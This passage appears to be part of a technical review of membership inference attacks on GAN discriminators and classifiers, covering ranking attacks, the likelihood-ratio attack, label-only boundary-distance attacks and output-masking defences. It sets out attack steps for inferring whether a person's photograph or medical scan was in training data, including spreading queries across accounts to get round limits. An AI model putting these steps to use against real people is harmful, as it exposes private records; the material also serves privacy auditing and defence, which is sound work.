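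The training wasn't unusually long either. Hayes and colleagues point out that the original DCGAN paper used twice as many weight updates as they did, adjusted for training set size. Their 250 to 400 epochs are also comparable to BigGAN's roughly 240 passes through ImageNet.

Still, the perfect scores depend on the details of training. *PrivGAN* (Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues, 2020) repeated the design with a random tenth of each collection as members and averaged ten runs. The hit rate was 72% on both the faces and CIFAR-10, 53% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 47% on MNIST. Training lasted 500 epochs, but in batches of 256 images rather than the 32 used by Hayes and colleagues. The face model therefore received at most about 3,000 weight updates, compared with about 10,000 in the 250 epochs that had produced a perfect attack. It was also a simpler, fully connected network.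 Either difference could explain the lower hit rate on faces, which is still about seven times the 10% expected from guessing.

Mukherjee and colleagues also computed the total variation distance between the score distributions of members and non-members. This equals the largest difference between true and false positive rates that any rule based only on the score can achieve. It was 0.91 on CIFAR-10, whereas the top-n rule's rates of 72% and 3% differ by only 0.69. On MNIST the limit was 0.44 and the top-n rule reached 0.41. An attacker could not compute this limit without knowing which samples are members, but it shows that a modest hit rate can understate how much the scores reveal.

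The retinal result has a different weakness because all the members had disease grades 2 to 4 and all the non-members had grades 0 or 1. A discriminator that had learned what a diseased retina looks like might therefore rank the members first without having memorised any scan. Hayes and colleagues could have ruled this out by holding back some diseased scans as non-members. The test on the ten most photographed people has a similar flaw, since its members and non-members are different people.

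Chen and colleagues appear to have chosen their CelebA training photographs by person too. They found that choosing this way made attacks on the generator easier, so their 0.91 may be somewhat high. The random 10% subsets of the faces and of CIFAR-10 avoid this problem.

### How far to trust a single call

Like an AUC, a hit rate does not show how reliable the highest-scoring picks are. BEGAN's 62% on the faces means that about 820 of the 1,323 people picked were members and about 503 were not, but the top-n rule labels them all as members. The errors might be concentrated near the bottom of the list, which would make the first few hundred picks reliable, or spread throughout it. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* treats high false positive rates as a shared weakness of membership inference attacks, because they reduce confidence in any individual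 prediction.

The perfect results are stronger on this point. They include no errors among 11,910 non-members, so the true false positive rate is probably below about 1 in 4,000. Among a million similar photographs, a threshold at the same score would then flag at most about 250 non-members, along with the 1,323 members. A regulator could use such a list but would still want other evidence before accusing anyone over a single photograph.

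### A null result on generated music

The same attack failed almost completely on a different kind of data in December 2025, when Chow, Samiullah and colleagues applied it to MuseGAN in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*. MuseGAN composes short passages for five instruments. It works with piano rolls, grids that record which notes each instrument plays at each moment, rather than with recorded sound.

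They trained one model on half of a collection of 21,425 piano rolls. To encourage overfitting, they trained a second on only a tenth of the collection for ten times as many rounds. For each model, they cut the piano rolls into 26,154 samples, scored them all with the discriminator, and labeled the n highest-scoring samples as members of the training set. They expected a high hit rate, citing the 95% that Hayes and colleagues had achieved.

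| | Model trained on half the data | Model trained on a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 12,992 | 2,639 |
| Non-members | 13,162 | 23,515 |
| Training rounds | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Expected from guessing | 49.7% | 10.1% |
| Average hit rate | 50.4% | 11.1% |
| Best hit rate | 51.2% | 13.4% |

Chow and colleagues describe the attack's performance on the second model as "even worse", but this compares 11% with 50% without accounting for the lower success rate of guessing on the second model. Relative to guessing, the two results are nearly the same. The attack picked 50.4% of members and 49.0% of non-members in the first model, and 11.1% of members and 10.0% of non-members in the second.

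They also note that the attack classified about 82% of all samples correctly in the second model, and suggest that this model may be overly cautious about labelling samples as members. But the top-n rule always labels 2,639 samples as members, whatever their scores. Picking 2,639 samples at random would also classify 82% correctly.

The best checkpoint of the second model may contain a faint signal. The attack found about 354 members there, while random picks would find about 266. Chance would rarely change that count by more than 30 if the samples were independent, but Chow and colleagues divided the collection by piece, so samples from one piece fall on the same side of the split and probably score alike. The excess also did not grow with training, since the hit rate peaked at 80,000 rounds and was back to 10.8% by 200,000.

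Chow and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that limited computing power or the model's architecture kept the model from overfitting. This is plausible for the model trained on half the data, because 20,000 rounds with batches of 32 would amount to about 49 passes through the training set, and DCGAN+VAE on CIFAR-10 showed little leakage until about epoch 250. It is less convincing for the other model, which would have seen each of its samples at least 76 times even if each round had used only one sample. But Chow and colleagues call this model "overfitted" because of how they trained it, and they report no separate measurement of overfitting.

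Their second explanation is that symbolic music is highly repetitive. If a drum pattern or chord sequence from a training piece also occurs in many other pieces, a discriminator that has memorised the pattern or sequence will score those pieces highly too. They cite earlier work in which speech generators also resisted membership inference better than image generators. If this explanation is right, the protection would come from the data, and other GANs trained on piano rolls should resist the attack too.

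A third possibility is a fault in the software. Chow and colleagues could not use the pretrained MuseGAN because of compatibility problems, so they trained their own from a later version of the code and tested one model of each kind. Training on a much smaller dataset would help distinguish between these explanations. With 64 training examples, Chen and colleagues found an AUC of 1.00 for all three GANs they had trained on medical records and location histories. If MuseGAN's discriminator could not pick out 64 training samples after long training, an error in the code would be a more likely cause than the nature of music.

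## Correcting the score for how easy each example is

The ranking attack compares the scores of different photographs, so any photograph that scores high looks like a member of the training set. But some photographs would score high even if the developer had never trained on them. To correct for this, an attacker can estimate how the same photograph would score if it were in the training set and if it weren't, then check which case fits the target's score better.

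### Why a raw score is ambiguous

An unseen photograph may score high because it is typical. A trained discriminator interpolates between the examples it has seen, so a new portrait that resembles hundreds of training portraits can score as high as they do. An ideal discriminator would not score an image higher for being typical.

A photograph outside the training set may also score high because the generator rarely makes anything like it. If a generator almost never produces people in motorcycle helmets, the density ratio is high for real photographs of them, whether or not they were in the training set. *Self-Diagnosing GAN* (2021) describes a training method that uses this effect to find the kinds of example a generator rarely produces. The method records the discriminator's estimate of the log density ratio for every training example over many steps, computes a "discrepancy score" from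 these estimates, and then trains more often on examples with high scores.

Scores vary widely even among members. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) ran the FFHQ portraits through the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2. The network had trained on all of these portraits, so membership cannot explain the differences between their scores. The scores rose steadily with brightness. The lowest-scoring portraits were all dark, and human raters labelled none of the top 100 faces as Black. Pink hair was common among the top-scoring portraits, although it is rare in the collection. Grissom and colleagues call this pathological, but it might also mean that the generator produces pink hair even more rarely than it appears in the collection. In an attack on such a network, a bright portrait from outside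 the training set could easily outrank a dark portrait that the network trained on.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested a simple attack that doesn't correct for how easy each image is, using an ordinary classifier trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attack treats images with a low loss, meaning that the classifier is confident in the correct class, as members. It was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should be most reliable, only 48% were members. Many of those images are easy for any classifier, so their loss is low even if they weren't in the training set.

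### The likelihood-ratio attack

To correct for this, Carlini and colleagues designed the *likelihood-ratio attack*, or LiRA. They built it for classifiers, but the steps are the same for a GAN:

1. Collect a pool of examples that resembles the target's training data and includes the candidates.
2. Draw many random halves of the pool, so that each candidate is in half of them, and train a shadow GAN on each one with the target's architecture and settings.
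3. Run a candidate x through every shadow discriminator, and separate the scores from GANs that trained on x from the scores from GANs that did not.
4. Fit a bell curve to each group of scores, which requires only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
5. Run x through the target's discriminator to get its score s, and divide the height of the "in" curve at s by the height of the "out" curve.
6. Call x a member if this ratio is above a chosen threshold.

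With N for the density of a bell curve, the ratio is

Λ(x) = N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²)

The attacker uses the same shadow GANs for every candidate in the pool. The Neyman–Pearson lemma supports using a likelihood ratio, since it shows that no other test finds more members at a given false positive rate. The lemma assumes that the attacker knows the two true distributions, but LiRA only estimates them.

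Suppose the target gives photograph A a score of 3.0. Shadow GANs that trained on A score it 3.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the others score it 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. At 3.0 the "in" curve has a height of 0.74 and the "out" curve 0.09, so the ratio is about 8. The score is eight times as likely if A is a member. Here are two more invented photographs for comparison:

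| Photograph | Target's score | Shadow scores with it | Shadow scores without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.2 ± 0.5 | 1.8 ± 0.6 | 8.2 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.1 ± 0.5 | 3.0 ± 0.5 | 0.98 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.4 ± 0.5 | −0.5 ± 0.5 | 2,900 |

B has the same score as A, but its two distributions nearly coincide, so the ratio is close to 1 and the score is almost no evidence of membership. C scores only half as high and would rank last by raw score, but it has by far the strongest evidence of membership, because a discriminator that had not trained on C would almost never score it as high as 1.5.

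The probability that a candidate is a member depends on both its ratio and how common members are. If one candidate in ten is a member, a ratio of 8.2 raises the probability that A is a member from 10% to 48%. If one in a thousand is, the probability rises only to 0.8%, and even C's ratio gives about 75%. Very large ratios may also be inaccurate. C's score lies four standard deviations above its "out" mean, and a few hundred shadow scores are too few to check whether the bell curve is accurate that far out.

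A bell curve fits some scores better than others. Carlini and colleagues found that it fits a classifier's logits well but its probabilities and losses poorly, and the discriminator's logit is the natural equivalent in a GAN. With a Wasserstein critic, only the differences between scores matter, so one shadow critic can score every image 50 points higher than another that is equally good. An attacker could remove this offset by taking each critic's average score on one fixed set of images and subtracting it from all of that critic's scores.

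The main obstacle is training time. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their tests. Each of their CIFAR-10 classifiers took six minutes to train, or about 26 hours for all 256. A large GAN can take days. Their *offline* version needs less computation. It uses only shadow models that did not train on the candidates, so the attacker can train them before knowing whom to look for. It estimates how often a non-member's score would be at least as high as the target's, which is 2.3% of the time for A, 50% for B, and about 0.003% for C. At an FPR of 0.1%, the offline version's TPR was at most 20% lower than that of the full attack with the same number of shadow models.

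On classifiers, the correction made a large difference at low FPRs, where an attacker needs it. At an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, the simple loss attack identified essentially no members, while LiRA identified 8.4%. On CIFAR-100, LiRA identified 27.6% at the same FPR. The share of correct calls on an equal mix of CIFAR-10 members and non-members rose only from 59.4% to 63.8%.

### LiRA on GANs

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, applied LiRA to GANs to compare them with diffusion models. They studied BigGAN, MHGAN and StyleGAN. They trained 256 GANs, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and used the discriminator's loss as the signal. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack identified fewer than 30% of the members, compared with 50% for diffusion models.

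A TPR just under 30% is still a serious leak. With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, the attack would correctly identify about 7,500 members and wrongly flag 25 non-members. Hayes and colleagues achieved a perfect ranking on CIFAR-10, but their GAN was an older design trained on only 6,000 images, so the difference between the two results does not show that calibration weakens an attack.

The loss may also have understated what the discriminators reveal. BigGAN's original design uses the hinge loss, which is zero for every real example that scores above 1. If Nasr and colleagues kept that loss, training images scoring 1.1 and 4 would have given them the same signal, and an attack using the raw scores might have found more.

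Some members can't be identified by any version of LiRA. In one set of diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, the hardest images to classify were all duplicates. If a photograph appears twice in the pool, a shadow model that did not receive one copy may have trained on the other, so the "in" and "out" distributions overlap and the ratio stays near 1. The easiest images to identify looked very different from the rest of CIFAR-10. The same should hold for discriminators, so the people with the most unusual records would be the most exposed.

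### Is a GAN more private than a diffusion model?

Nasr and colleagues conclude that diffusion models are less private than GANs, but the two attacks they compare use different signals. A diffusion model has no discriminator, so the attacker adds noise to a candidate image, has the model predict the noise, and uses the error, which tends to be lower for members. The result depends on the amount of noise and the random draw, so Nasr and colleagues searched for the most revealing noise level, averaged the error over repeated draws, and included mirrored copies of each image. Averaging and mirroring raised the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 7% to 44% in one experiment. If the most exposed GAN was anywhere near the 30% ceiling, a basic attack on the diffusion model would have made the GAN look less private.

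Most of that tuning is legitimate, because a discriminator normally gives the same image the same score every time, so its attacker has no random noise to average out. But such a comparison measures the best attack researchers have found for each model, and they may have searched harder for one than the other.

Their search for copied images is fairer in this respect, because it applies the same test to the output of both kinds of model. From about a million samples, they recovered 1,280 training images from diffusion models and 361 from a StyleGAN trained on half of the data, but the diffusion total came from 16 models. They also took a million samples from each of two diffusion models and five GANs published by other researchers. The diffusion models yielded 301 and 232 training images, and the GANs yielded between 49 and 150. The best of those GANs matched the best diffusion model in image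 quality but yielded half as many copies. These results are good evidence that the diffusion models' outputs reveal more than the GANs' outputs do, but they don't show how much the discriminator reveals, because it can memorise images that the generator never copies.

Matsumoto, Miura and Yanai (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, found a less consistent pattern. They attacked a DCGAN by ranking its discriminator's raw scores and a diffusion model by its denoising error, with no shadow models for either. When they used fewer training images, they trained for more epochs, so that the total number of images processed stayed about the same. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%:

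| Training images | CIFAR-10, GAN | CIFAR-10, diffusion | CelebA, GAN | CelebA, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 6.5% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 6,000 | 69.8% | 5.7% | 8.3% | 65.3% |
| 600 | 99.5% | 100% | 19.8% | 100% |

With 6,000 images, the GAN leaked about twelve times as much as the diffusion model on CIFAR-10, while the diffusion model leaked about eight times as much as the GAN on CelebA. Matsumoto and colleagues call the two kinds of model comparably resistant, but in their data, which model leaks more seems to depend on the dataset and its size. Their DCGAN made poor CIFAR-10 images, so its leakage there may not represent better GANs.

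#### Models trained with differential privacy

In September 2025 Sebag and colleagues tested whether the gap persists under differentially private training, which limits each record's influence on the weights and adds noise. They split MNIST in half, then trained the target on digits from one half and their 20 shadow models on random parts of the other. They repeated this for several values of the privacy budget ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection.

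They tried two training schedules for the private GANs. One used a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update, and the other adapted this number to how well the discriminator recognised synthetic images. The table shows the attack's AUC and, in brackets, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of image quality for which lower is better:

| Privacy budget ε | GAN, fixed schedule | GAN, adaptive schedule | Diffusion model |
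|---|---|---|---|
| No private training | 0.74 (5.1) | Not tested | 0.75 (3.1) |
| 10 | 0.53 (39.7) | 0.51 (18.6) | 0.60 (14.1) |
| 5 | 0.50 (101.8) | 0.49 (34.1) | 0.55 (30.2) |
| 1 | 0.49 (183.2) | 0.48 (73.2) | 0.52 (72.9) |

Without private training, the two kinds of model leaked about equally by this measure. At ε = 10, the attack was already close to guessing on the GANs but still worked somewhat on the diffusion model. Image quality does not explain the difference. At ε = 1, the adaptive GAN and the diffusion model had almost the same FID, yet the attack flagged 8% of members and 7% of non-members for the GAN, compared with 36% and 26% for the diffusion model.

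However, Sebag and colleagues attacked the GANs and the diffusion model differently. For the GANs, they trained a single classifier on the raw logits of all digits together, which makes no allowance for digits that are easy for any discriminator. For the diffusion model, they used a form of LiRA on the denoising error. This attack was more refined, though it could not be fully calibrated to each digit because no shadow model had trained on the target's own digits. An AUC of 0.50 may therefore mean that a private GAN leaks almost nothing or that the attack was too crude to detect the leak. Running LiRA on the discriminators' logits, with shadow GANs trained on random halves of a shared pool, would help settle this.

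Sebag and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the gap. It rests on *uniform stability*: a training procedure is β-stable if removing one record changes the loss on any example by at most β. Suppose also that the score changes by at most L_s for each unit of change in the loss, and that the probability density of the scores never exceeds Q. Then any attack that thresholds the score satisfies

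TPR − FPR ≤ 2 Q L_s β

With Q = 0.5, L_s = 2 and β = 0.02, for example, the TPR could exceed the FPR by at most 4 percentage points. For private training they derive

β ≤ 2LCαT / m

where m is the number of training records, T the number of updates, α the learning rate, C the cap on each record's contribution to an update, and L the most that the score can change per unit of change in the weights. For diffusion models the bound has an additional factor, which is large because their training loss gives heavy weight to errors on images with little noise. Diffusion models also tend to train for more updates.

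This argument compares two upper limits, and a higher limit does not prove that more information leaks. The limit for GANs also becomes less informative as memorisation increases. L_s equals e^u/(e^u − 1), where u is the smallest loss on any example. If the discriminator gives a memorised image a logit of 5, the loss on that image is about 0.0067 and L_s is about 150, which can easily push the limit above 1 and make it useless. The formula also doesn't include the amount of added noise, so the argument cannot explain why leakage falls as ε shrinks. The experiments are better evidence, but they cover only one simple dataset.

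### Choosing a threshold without shadow models

An attacker who uses LiRA still has to choose a threshold for the ratio, and thresholds set on shadow models can be unreliable. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tested this on classifiers in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They set thresholds on shadow models for an FPR of 0.001%, but the actual FPR averaged 0.033% on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to limit overfitting. On average, 91% of the flagged images were members if 10% of candidates were members, and 67% if 1% were. LiRA also flagged a considerably different set of images when they repeated the whole procedure with new random seeds.

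Limiting overfitting also weakened the attack, cutting its true-positive rate from 10.3% to 2.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These results may be too optimistic for GANs, because a discriminator that has memorised its training images, as BigGAN's had, is closer to the classifiers that did overfit. On those classifiers, the flagged images were still mostly members.

The alternative is to set the threshold on the target model itself, using real examples known not to be members. *Tunable Privacy Risk Evaluation of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kaabachi, Briki and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a test for hospitals and other data holders that want to check a GAN before releasing synthetic images. The evaluator runs a reference set of unseen images through the discriminator and sets the threshold at the score that only a chosen share of them exceed. A second set of unseen images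 then shows whether the actual FPR is close to that chosen share. Repeating this for many FPRs traces the curve of TPR against FPR. The method requires no shadow models and no knowledge of n, the size of the training set.

They trained DCGANs on small greyscale chest X-rays and retinal scans, with four random seeds for each dataset, and compared their method with the top-n rule. *Precision* is the share of flagged images that are members, and *balanced accuracy* is the average of the TPR and the share of non-members left unflagged. The two are always equal for the top-n rule when there are as many members as non-members, as there were here.

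| Images | Top-n rule, both measures | Tunable method, balanced accuracy | Tunable method, precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays for pneumonia | 73% | 74% | 79% |
| Chest X-rays, general | 88% | 90% | 96% |
| Retinal scans | 82% | 83% | 87% |

The tunable method gains precision because it can move to a stricter threshold, where it flags fewer images and is right more often. Both methods rank images by the same discriminator score, and Kaabachi and colleagues describe the top-n rule as a special case of theirs, one point on the same curve. The table also reports the best value over several thresholds, which slightly favours the tunable method.

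The evaluator gains control over the false positive rate, within the limits of the reference set. With 1,000 reference images, a target rate of 0.1% depends on a single image, so reliable estimates at very low rates require many thousands of images. The reference images must also resemble the training data. If they came from a different scanner that made every image darker, the discriminator might score them all lower, and the threshold would be too lenient.

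Because the method applies one threshold to every image, it can't separate the effect of training membership on the score from the effect of how easy the image is. In the invented example, it would classify A and B the same way and rate C as least likely to be a training image. An audit that uses this method and finds little leakage could therefore miss a few unusual patients whom LiRA would identify with confidence.

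*Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, describes an attack on diffusion models that falls between the two. The attacker trains a regression model on non-members to predict the range of reconstruction errors to expect for a given image, and counts an image as a member if its error is unusually low for an image of its kind. For a discriminator, the regression model would learn from reference images what score to expect from, say, a dark portrait or a bright one, and the attacker would flag portraits that score well above that. This would correct for brightness and other visible features, and would require training only one extra model. The attacker would still need shadow models trained on a particular image to learn how much training on it raises its score.

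## What a label reveals when the score is hidden

An owner who worries about score-based attacks can return only the label "real" or "fake", or a rounded probability. Suppose a discriminator gives three real photographs logits of 1.8, 3.0 and 5.0. The attacker would see the following:

| Output | First photograph | Second photograph | Third photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Real | Real | Real |
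| Probability to one decimal | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Probability to two decimals | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Logit | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

A discriminator that has memorised its training set gives most members a probability near the top of the range, where rounding hides the most information. Two decimals are still enough to rank these three photographs correctly.

A gradient can reveal more than a logit. The gradient with respect to the input shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the logit. Dividing the logit by the gradient's length gives a rough estimate of how far the photograph is from the nearest image with the opposite label. Label-only attacks can need thousands of queries to find that distance. An attacker who has the weights can also compute gradients with respect to them. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on classifiers and notes that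 such internal signals can reveal more about membership than predictions alone. But *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that attacks using only outputs can approximate those with full access. It is unclear how much a gradient would add for a discriminator.

### The simplest label attack, worked on BigGAN

The simplest rule is to call a photograph a member if the discriminator labels it "real". Brock and colleagues' memorisation test on BigGAN shows how well this rule would have worked as an attack, although they did not try it as one. The discriminator labelled over 98% of training images (the TPR) and 50% to 55% of validation images (the FPR) "real", so the balanced accuracy would be about 71.5% to 74%.

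In a pool of 1,000 photographs with 100 members, the rule would flag 98 members and 450 to 495 non-members. About 17% of the flagged photographs would be members, compared with 10% of the whole pool. The attacker also can't make the rule stricter, because that would require raising a threshold on the score, which is hidden.

The label "fake" is much stronger evidence. Only about 2 of the 100 members would receive it, along with 405 to 450 non-members, so the chance that a photograph labelled "fake" is a member drops from 10% to about 0.5%. One query to this discriminator would therefore be a fairly good way to rule out that a photograph was in the training set, but a poor way to confirm it.

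Researchers use the same rule as a baseline for attacks on classifiers, where it calls an example a member if the classifier predicts its class correctly. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call it the *gap attack*, because its accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members is

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

For BigGAN's discriminator, with accuracies of 98% and 50%, this gives the same 74%.

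### Recovering confidence by perturbing the input

An attacker who can make more queries can measure how much an input must change before its label flips. In logistic regression, the simplest two-way classifier, this recovers the hidden score exactly, up to a constant factor. The logit is w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and the distance from x to the boundary between the two labels is

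(w·x + b) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If w = (3, 4), its length is 5, so an input with a logit of 2.5 is 0.5 from the boundary and one with a logit of 5 is 1.0 from it. Ranking inputs by distance gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. A deep network's boundary is curved, so there the match is only approximate.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried several ways of estimating this distance. The one that needs the fewest queries shifts or rotates an image slightly and checks whether the label stays the same. Another adds random noise many times and counts how often the classifier still gives the right label. The most precise, an algorithm called HopSkipJump, starts from an image with a different label and moves along the boundary towards the candidate, using only the classifier's labels.

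Against a CIFAR-100 classifier trained on 30,000 images, the boundary-distance attack correctly identified membership for 88.0% of an equal mix of members and non-members, compared with 88.1% for an attack that used full confidence scores. However, the gap attack reached 83.5% with one query per image. On CIFAR-10, the boundary-distance attack needed about 2,500 queries per image to match the confidence attack, which would have cost roughly 25 cents at a commercial service's prices.

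Li and Zhang (2021) independently found similar results in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*. On their most overfitted CIFAR-10 classifier, changing the label took an average perturbation of 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. The AUC was already 0.82 with 131 queries per image. But for one face classifier, the guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary was slightly smaller on average for members (0.057) than for non-members (0.061).

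These averages don't show how weak label-only attacks can be at low false positive rates. In *OSLO*, Peng, Roh and colleagues (2024) found that the best earlier label-only attack identified only 0.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-100. Easy images lie far from the boundary, and get high scores, whether or not the classifier trained on them.

Peng and colleagues correct for this with a single query per candidate:

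1. Train several surrogate classifiers on separate data from the same distribution.
2. Distort the candidate gradually until the surrogates' confidence in its correct class falls below a chosen level.
3. Send the distorted image to the target, and call the candidate a member if the target still predicts the correct class.

The surrogates were not trained on the candidate, so the distortion should be just enough to fool a model that did not train on it. This attack identified 6.7% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, and 18.9% at an FPR of 1%, where earlier attacks identified at most 2.7%. It needs only a single query, but the CIFAR surrogates required 25,000 additional images.

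*Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a different correction. The attack moves each candidate towards a plain white image in equal steps, counts the steps before the label changes, and compares the count with those from 256 shadow models that did not train on the candidate. With 30 to 50 queries per image, it caught 1.6% to 2.9% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with at most 0.34% for earlier attacks. It caught 0.16% and 0.68% on two traffic-sign classifiers that overfitted less, with training accuracy 7 and 8 percentage points above test accuracy.

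An attacker with many candidates can also copy the classifier. *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) trains a copy on the target's labels, then measures all distances on the copy without querying the target again. Membership accuracy on the copy was within 1% to 5% of that on the original. The originals were easy targets because Oksuz and colleagues had deliberately overfitted them to nearly 100% training accuracy.

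### Would the same attack work on a discriminator?

No one appears to have published a label-only attack on a GAN's discriminator. Hayes and colleagues ranked samples by their full scores, and Mukherjee and colleagues define attacks on the discriminator alone as functions of D(x). HopSkipJump would run on a discriminator without modification, because it needs only labels that differ between some inputs. It is harder to predict whether a sample's distance from the decision boundary, which HopSkipJump estimates, would reveal membership in the training set.

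BigGAN's accuracy gap is a reason to expect that distances to the discriminator's decision boundary would reveal membership. The gap is 43 to 48 percentage points, compared with 24 to 33 points in the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Li and colleagues attacked. The discriminator already labels about half of the non-members "fake", so the attacker would need distances only to separate members from the other half.

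Training members may not lie farther from the decision boundary than unseen images if the discriminator has memorised them. If memorisation were complete, each member would sit on a narrow peak, with a high score but a boundary very close by. An unseen photograph in a broad "real" region could then be farther from the boundary than a member, the reverse of the usual pattern.

Limiting how fast the score can change makes such narrow peaks less likely. If the score can change by at most K for each unit of distance, a photograph with score D(x) is at least |D(x)|/K from any point where the score is zero. With K = 2, for example, a score of 3 means a distance of at least 1.5. Spectral normalisation, which BigGAN uses, sets such a limit, but K can be large in a deep network.

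Discriminators without special protection seem to have boundaries close to their inputs. *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (2020) describes an attack that repeatedly adjusts an image along the gradient. The attack fooled ordinary discriminators in three to four steps on average, with changes that were hard to see. Small distances could still differ between members and non-members, but measuring them accurately would take more queries.

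An attacker should therefore check the direction of the signal before using it. Researchers use different directions even for classifiers, and Oksuz and colleagues count the examples *closer* to the boundary as members. Hamdache and colleagues use about 30 to 100 examples of known membership to choose both the threshold and its direction. The same check would work on a discriminator if the attacker had such examples.

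#### Labels from a Wasserstein critic

The simple rule of treating every image labeled "real" as a training-set member can fail completely for a Wasserstein critic, because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. Two equally good critics could score the same photographs differently, one giving them all positive scores and the other all negative.

*Moreau-Yosida f-divergences* (2021) shows this happening in practice, with a critic's outputs drifting during training. It stops the drift by subtracting the critic's output on one fixed input, such as an image of all zeros. The sign then indicates only whether a photograph scores higher than that input, not whether the photograph is real.

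An owner who wants useful labels must choose a threshold, perhaps midway between the average real and synthetic scores, and the attack's TPR and FPR would depend on that choice. Even with an arbitrary threshold, an attacker could measure how much each photograph must be altered before its label changes, as long as both labels occur.

### What class labels add

A discriminator that takes a class label gives the attacker more questions to ask about the same photograph. Many conditional GANs, including BigGAN, use a *projection discriminator*. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) gives its score as

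D(x, y) = h(x)·e(y) + b(x)

Here h(x) is a list of features that the network extracts from the image, e(y) is a list of numbers it has learned for the class y, and b(x) is a part of the score that doesn't depend on the class. If an attacker scores the same photograph under the right class y and a wrong class y′, the difference is

D(x, y) − D(x, y′) = h(x)·(e(y) − e(y′))

The term b(x) cancels. Here are two invented photographs of dogs:

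| | b(x) | Score as "dog" | Score as "cat" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Second photograph | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Both score 2.0 under the right class, but most of the second's score comes from b(x), perhaps because it is bright. If the network memorises each training image together with its class, members should have larger differences, and the attacker could partly correct for easy images without training shadow models. However, the difference could also be large because the photograph shows an unmistakable dog. Subtracting b(x) would also discard any sign of membership it contains.

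Mislabelled training images might be the most exposed. If the training set contains a dog photograph labelled "cat", a discriminator that has memorised the pair may score the photograph higher as "cat" than as "dog", which would rarely happen with an unseen photograph of a dog. In medical data the class itself may be private, such as a disease grade, and an attacker could score a patient's scan under every grade to guess which one is in the record.

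Class labels could also help an attacker who sees only "real" or "fake". BigGAN's discriminator accepts an image with any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the attacker could submit one photograph under each class and count how often the answer is "real". No published experiment appears to compare members and non-members under right and wrong classes.

When the discriminator also *predicts* the class, the attacker can treat it as an ordinary classifier and apply label-only attacks directly. The discriminator in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* has both a projection term and a class-predicting branch, so it could be open to both kinds of attack.

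### Hiding, rounding and perturbing outputs as a defence

Choquette-Choo and colleagues use the term *confidence masking* for defences that obscure a model's scores but leave its labels almost unchanged. One of these, MemGuard, alters a classifier's confidence scores to mislead attackers without ever changing the predicted class. They tested it on classifiers for four kinds of records. The table gives the share of correct calls on an equal mix of members and non-members:

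| Records | Gap attack | Confidence attack, no defence | Confidence attack, MemGuard | Noise attack on labels, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard reduced the confidence attack to guessing but had no effect on attacks that use labels. Even the gap attack, which needs one query and no special skill, worked. The confidence attack failed partly because Choquette-Choo and colleagues, like MemGuard's designers, had tuned it on shadow models without the defence. They suggest comparing the two attacks. If a confidence attack does much worse than the gap attack, the defence is probably hiding the leak rather than removing it.

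A masked discriminator would have the same problem. If BigGAN's owner hid the scores but kept the labels, the simple rule's balanced accuracy would still be over 71%. The attacker would find it harder to make confident accusations, though, because they could no longer pick out the few highest scores. It is unknown how much of that ability a perturbation attack could restore.

Random noise offers little protection if the owner adds new noise for each query. If the noise added to a logit has a standard deviation of 1, averaging 100 scores for the same image reduces the error to 0.1. The owner can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same image, but the attacker can submit 100 copies with tiny differences and average their scores.

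The owner can protect against a single query by moving the threshold. If they lowered it until 99.9% of members and 98% of unseen photographs counted as "real", the simple rule's balanced accuracy would fall to about 51%, but more synthetic images would also pass as real. An attacker could still try to measure distances to the new boundary.

Query limits make HopSkipJump harder to run. Peng and colleagues point out that its long runs of similar images are also easy to detect. But an attacker can spread queries over several accounts, and a one-shot attack would fit within almost any limit.

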